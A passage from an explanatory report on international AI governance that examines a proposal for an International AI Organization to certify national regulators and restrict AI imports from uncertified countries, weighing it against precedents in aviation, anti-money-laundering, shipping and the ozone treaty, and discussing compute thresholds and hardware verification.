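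None of these threats was specifically about the AI Act. That could change if the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic over the summer's intrusions. The EU could respond with its own tariffs, but a smaller country with the hypothetical ban would have much less to threaten in return. Its best protection might be a test that the leading American models can pass, because their developers would then have little reason to ask the US government for help.

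## A proposal to certify countries and refuse AI from the rest

A country that refuses unsafe AI on its own gives up some trade and has little effect on developers abroad. In 2023 Robert Trager and eleven co-authors, two of them from Microsoft, proposed that countries refuse it together. They want an International AI Organization (IAIO) to write minimum standards for how governments regulate civilian AI, and to certify each country that meets them. Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified ones. Under this approach, called jurisdictional certification, the organisation would assess governments and leave them to assess companies.

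To earn a certificate, a government would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. American officials, for example, would inspect American companies, and the international organisation would check the officials' work. Trager and colleagues propose this division largely to protect secrets. Testing a frontier model thoroughly can reveal how its developer built it, and the United States would be very unlikely to let an international body with Chinese staff look that closely at OpenAI.

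The proposal sketches three licences that certified countries might have to require:

| Who needs a licence | What the regulator would demand |
|---|---|
| Developers of any model above a set amount of training computation, for example 10²⁴ operations | Details of the data, training and hardware beforehand; a risk assessment; controls on who can use, retrain or copy the model |
| Companies that train large models | Proof of good security and a record of following the rules |
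| Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips | An account of all chips bought; protection against theft; reports on customers who train frontier models |

The licences would support each other, because a data centre could not rent chips to an unlicensed company. Unlike most market access rules, they would also apply before a company finishes a model. A regulator could delay a training run until the company had shown how it would isolate the model during tests.

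The trade restriction would cover AI products and any other product developed using AI from an uncertified country. Customs officers might have to turn away a bicycle, for example, because an engineer used such AI to design its frame. Members could also withhold specialised chips from uncertified countries, though certification alone would not entitle a country to buy them.

### Why members would enforce the rules

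Each member of an agreement would normally rather keep trading with countries that break the rules and leave enforcement to the other members, which is known as the free-rider problem. If Norway bans imports from such a country, Norwegian companies lose business, while every other member gets the extra safety without giving up any trade.

Trager and colleagues suggest making the import ban a condition of the certificate. If Norway kept buying from an uncertified country, it would lose its own certificate and its free access to every other certified market. Enforcing the ban would then be in Norway's own interest. Members that wanted to spare Norway would have to get the rules changed, which takes effort and agreement.

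Somebody must still withdraw a country's certificate if it breaks the rules. That is easy enough with a small market like Norway. But if the EU or the United States broke the rules, the other members would have to cut themselves off from a market they depend on, and might well find a reason not to. Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a few key markets could weaken or end the agreement. They also expect the strict version to need more political will at the start.

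### Aviation audits and the American ratings

The proposal borrows heavily from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines and airports, but it can't ground planes. Countries with attractive markets impose the penalties, above all the United States, whose Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether other countries meet ICAO's standards. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the agency rates a country's oversight, not individual airlines. If a country fails, its airlines cannot add flights to the United States, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights as their own.

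The FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021. By the first half of 2023, the main Mexican airlines' share of the market between the two countries had fallen from 32% to about 27%, the news service Argus calculated. Mexico overhauled its civil aviation law, as David Shepardson reported for Reuters, and the FAA sent experts to help fix the problems. The FAA restored the rating in September 2023, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). So losing part of one market, without a complete ban, was enough to make a large country change its law.

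When the FAA began rating countries in the 1990s, it found deficiencies in two-thirds of them. By 2022, 90% of the rated countries met the standards, according to a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022). The FAA presents this as evidence that the programme works. It probably does, but since 2013 the FAA has removed countries from the list if they have no flights to the United States and little contact with it. Some countries that never improved may therefore have dropped out of the count, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

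ICAO's own audits cover more countries and show slower progress. The *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives each country a score, which is the percentage of several hundred questions on which its oversight is satisfactory. The average for 159 countries rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. Where ICAO could compare two audits of the same country, the score rose in 50 cases and fell in 39.

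Countries did much better at passing laws than at acting on them. They scored 78% on average for having basic aviation legislation, but only 57% for resolving the safety problems they found. In West and Central Africa the scores were 83% and 36%. An AI organisation that certified countries mainly by reading their statutes would make a lot of mistakes.

It would also have to work faster than ICAO, which carried out 20 audits and related activities in 2025 and recorded seven postponements, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). At that pace, ICAO would need almost ten years to reach each of its 193 members once. A ten-year-old inspection of an AI regulator would predate the release of ChatGPT by about six years.

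Fatal air accidents have become much rarer relative to traffic. ICAO credits its audits along with better technology and other safety measures, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Aviation also has two advantages that AI lacks. A plane has to land where officials can see it, and governments agree on what a crash is.

### Money-laundering lists and port inspections

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is in some ways a better comparison, because money moves between countries almost as invisibly as software does. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It reviews countries against 40 recommendations, checks whether their systems achieve 11 outcomes, and puts those with serious weaknesses on a public "grey" or "black" list. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They add that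 money laundering is hard to measure, so the figures do not show how much it has fallen.

The lists work largely because banks act on them. A bank that deals with a grey-listed country expects more questions from its own regulator, so it charges more, asks for more paperwork or stops doing business there. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. No government had to decide to impose a penalty each time. Insurers and cloud companies might play a similar role for AI by charging more for products that rely on models from an uncertified country.

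However, the FATF has been gentler with the United States, its most powerful member. It grey-listed Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, but it has never grey-listed the United States, even though in 2016 its reviewers gave American rules on identifying companies' real owners the lowest possible grade.

In shipping, the International Maritime Organization audits governments but, like ICAO, cannot enforce its standards. Port officials enforce them by delaying, detaining or refusing ships. Because they can inspect the ship itself, a well-run ship from a badly run country may still be let in. A pure certification system for AI would give a careful developer in an uncertified country no such chance. Many shipowners also shop for regulators by registering their ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia, where they do little other business. An AI developer could move its training to whichever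 certified country had the most relaxed inspectors.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the closest precedent for refusing goods from countries outside an agreement. Its members had to stop importing these chemicals from countries that had not joined, and later to stop exporting the chemicals to them. They also restricted products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and aerosol cans. A country outside the treaty could avoid these restrictions by showing that it kept to the same limits.

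Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article on the environmental news site Earth.Org. The treaty's trade limits helped by making it unattractive to stay outside and keep producing. It also helped that only a few companies made most of the chemicals, and that the largest could sell substitutes. Richer members paid into a fund that covered developing countries' costs, and those countries got ten extra years to comply. The AI proposal includes a similar trade threat, but it offers no substitute to a developer whose most profitable model is also dangerous.

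The members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a banned solvent. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. A ban on bicycles designed with an uncertified model would face the same difficulty, and inspectors would not even have a factory process to look for.

### Which treaties work

In a study published in 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to find out how well treaties work in general. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that they searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records, and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. They then statistically combined the results of the 82 better studies. The treaties dealt with the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters, security, or trade and finance.

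Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only the trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Some of the others may have done harm. The UN's convention on children's rights, for example, was associated with an increase in child labour, perhaps because repressive governments were praised for signing it and then faced no consequences. In the other five fields, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. That is discouraging for the Council of Europe's AI convention, which relies on reports and discussion.

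The study also found that treaties negotiated in smaller groups did better. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*, co-author Mathieu Poirier suggested that members of a small group may already be like-minded or feel more accountable to each other.

Trager and colleagues cite the study as evidence that agreements with a trade component are more likely to succeed, but this stretches the finding. In a trade treaty, governments usually commit to something that their own exporters want and that officials can count. The AI organisation would instead use trade to obtain careful supervision of laboratories, a combination that Hoffman's team did not test. Their result on enforcement is more relevant, but it is weaker evidence. Governments may be readiest to accept sanctions in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make the sanctions look more effective than they are.

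### When joining pays

Whether a country would join depends partly on what it stands to lose. Let *s* be the share of its AI revenue that it earns in certified markets, and *c* the cost of meeting the standards as a share of all its AI revenue. If it stays out, it loses the certified markets and keeps 1 − *s* of its revenue, whereas if it joins, it keeps every market and has 1 − *c* left after meeting the standards. Joining therefore leaves it with more money when *s* is larger than *c*.

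A small exporter might earn €70 of every €100 in certified markets and have to pay €20 to comply. It would keep €30 if it stayed out and €80 if it joined, so it would join. A large producer that sells mostly at home might earn only €15 of every €100 in certified markets. At the same compliance cost, it would keep €85 outside and €80 inside, so it would stay out. The United States and China are much closer to the second case than Singapore or Israel is, because their companies have huge home markets that no foreign organisation can close.

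Complying would probably also cost them more, because the licences apply mainly to frontier models. Both governments would count any loss of their technological lead as part of that cost. If the organisation weakened its standards until compliance cost the large producer only €10, that country would keep €90 by joining, so it would join, but the standards might then be too weak to prevent an accident.

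The large producer's decision also affects other countries' decisions. If the small exporter earns €50 of its €70 in the large producer's market, and the large producer stays out, certified markets are worth only €20 to the small exporter. That equals its cost of compliance, so it gains nothing by joining. If it joined, it would also have to stop importing the large producer's AI. This is a good reason to start with big markets. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests beginning with "just a few major players", whose trade rules would then draw in the others.

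The chip restrictions further disadvantage countries that stay out, but again unevenly. American companies design most of the advanced chips, and China already faces American export controls that a certificate would not necessarily lift.

American AI companies earn a good deal in Europe, so *s* may be high enough to interest Washington. But the formula leaves out whether Europe would carry out the threat. The EU already certifies countries for data protection. The European Commission decides which countries protect personal data adequately, and companies can send data there freely. The EU's highest court struck down the arrangement for the United States in 2015 and its replacement in 2020. Each time, the Commission negotiated another one because so many businesses depended on the transfers. It would probably be just as reluctant to cut off OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together.

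### Bicycles, downloads and poor countries

Tracing every use of AI through supply chains looks hopeless. Forest certification has a similar problem, because certified wood looks like any other wood, and handles it by letting certified wood pass only between certified companies. That works for a few materials, but almost every product will soon involve some AI. Members could reasonably limit the ban to AI systems, hosted services and goods that contain AI. They would lose some leverage over manufacturers but hardly any safety, since using AI to design a bicycle's frame doesn't make the bicycle more dangerous. The narrower ban would also be easier to defend under WTO rules.

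Downloadable weights are a more serious problem. A certified country's regulator could stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model, which no border check can do. If a developer in an uncertified country published one, members could only forbid their own companies to host it or build on it. The threat of lost sales is also weak against a developer that gives its model away, because it has fewer sales to lose.

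A fixed limit on training computation goes out of date as training methods improve and the largest training runs grow. Better methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computation, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests adjusting the limit when a new model matches an older one this way. If a developer needed only a tenth of the computation, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would fall to 10²⁴. Growth in the largest runs is a reason to raise the limit instead, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. The organisation would have to decide whether to lower the limit to catch every model above a certain level of danger, or raise it to watch only the leaders. Testing what models can do would help, although Al Ramiah and colleagues point out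 that such tests miss dangers nobody has thought of.

Rivalry between the major powers may do the most damage to the plan. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that these powers shared an interest in safe aviation and in keeping nuclear weapons from other states, but that their interests in AI diverge more. They suggest reserving seats on the board for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. That might persuade the United States and China to take part, but it would also let them weaken the standards or protect each other's certificates. A group of friendly countries could start faster and share more information, but China would probably regard the group's certificates as a trade weapon.

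The organisation could inspect companies on behalf of poorer countries, so that their governments would not need to build their own technical agencies. Similar help has worked in aviation. After ICAO found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained Kyrgyz officials on site, and Kyrgyzstan resolved the problem.

But a poor country could lose more than the cost of running a regulator. If China were uncertified and Kenya wanted a certificate, Kenya might have to give up cheap Chinese models as well. Kenya exports little AI, so *s* is small, and its *c* would include the harm to clinics and schools that lost a tool they could afford. To be fair to Kenya, an agreement would need something like the ozone treaty's fund and extra time to comply, or a guaranteed supply of certified AI at a similar price. Trager and colleagues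 want the organisation, or a separate one, to share safe AI technology widely, but they don't say who would pay.

### Checking the checkers

The organisation would need a way to check whether a government was telling the truth about its developers. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of using hardware to monitor AI, verify claims about it or enforce limits on it. Some already exist. Cloud companies know from their billing records how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy, at least when the customer isn't trying to hide it. Power meters can reveal a large data centre but cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

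The tools a treaty most needs are the least ready. One is a tamper-resistant counter on each chip that records how much computation the chip has done. Ansari cites estimates that the counter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years to get it onto enough chips. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, enough chips would have the counter between late 2031 and 2034, by which time chip production may have spread to more countries. Ansari thinks a counter that can be defeated would still be good enough, as long as inspectors could see that somebody had tampered with it.

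Jurisdictional certification needs such tools less than a treaty between hostile states would, because a national regulator can enter a data centre and ask for the records. But Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on what companies report about their own training, with no independent technical check. Under present practice, the organisation would be certifying governments that don't verify what their developers report.

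Al Ramiah and colleagues want to go further and prevent anyone from training a model above an agreed limit. They propose a worldwide register of advanced chips, and chips that stop working on large jobs without a valid licence. This would cover developers whom an import ban cannot influence because they don't care about export markets. The few countries that make the chips would need to co-operate.

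Few countries seem ready for certification of any kind. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators. Most had made reasonable progress in setting up institutions but were weaker at testing models and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the twelve authors of the 2023 proposal, led the work with two Chinese researchers, and staff from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei contributed. The report recommends that governments co-ordinate verification so that others can check safety commitments and track them over time. Its five priorities do not include trade penalties, which may be why people from both sides could agree on the list.

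Mutual recognition is a gentler way to use the same checks. Trager and colleagues describe international schemes for electrical equipment in which testing bodies review each other's work and countries agree not to repeat the tests. According to the Federal Register, the United States has agreements with some countries to accept each other's aviation approvals, and the FAA suspends this acceptance when it has serious doubts about a country's oversight. Recognition is therefore a reward that a government can lose without losing access to the whole market.

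Governments have taken only small steps towards this for AI. The EU AI Act allows assessment bodies outside the EU to certify high-risk systems if the EU has an agreement with their country, but the provision affects few systems and does not cover tests of frontier models. The American and British institutes that tested Kimi K3 together have a better basis for accepting each other's results, since each has seen how the other works. The institution that the September 2026 Call asked UN members to explore could extend such joint testing to more countries.

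A group of countries could begin by giving faster approval to models that a trusted foreign regulator had tested, while still admitting other models after testing those themselves. A developer in an uncertified country would face a delay of some months but could still sell in these countries. That delay may be too small to change how an American or Chinese laboratory works, but the importing countries would be much more likely to enforce it than a ban.
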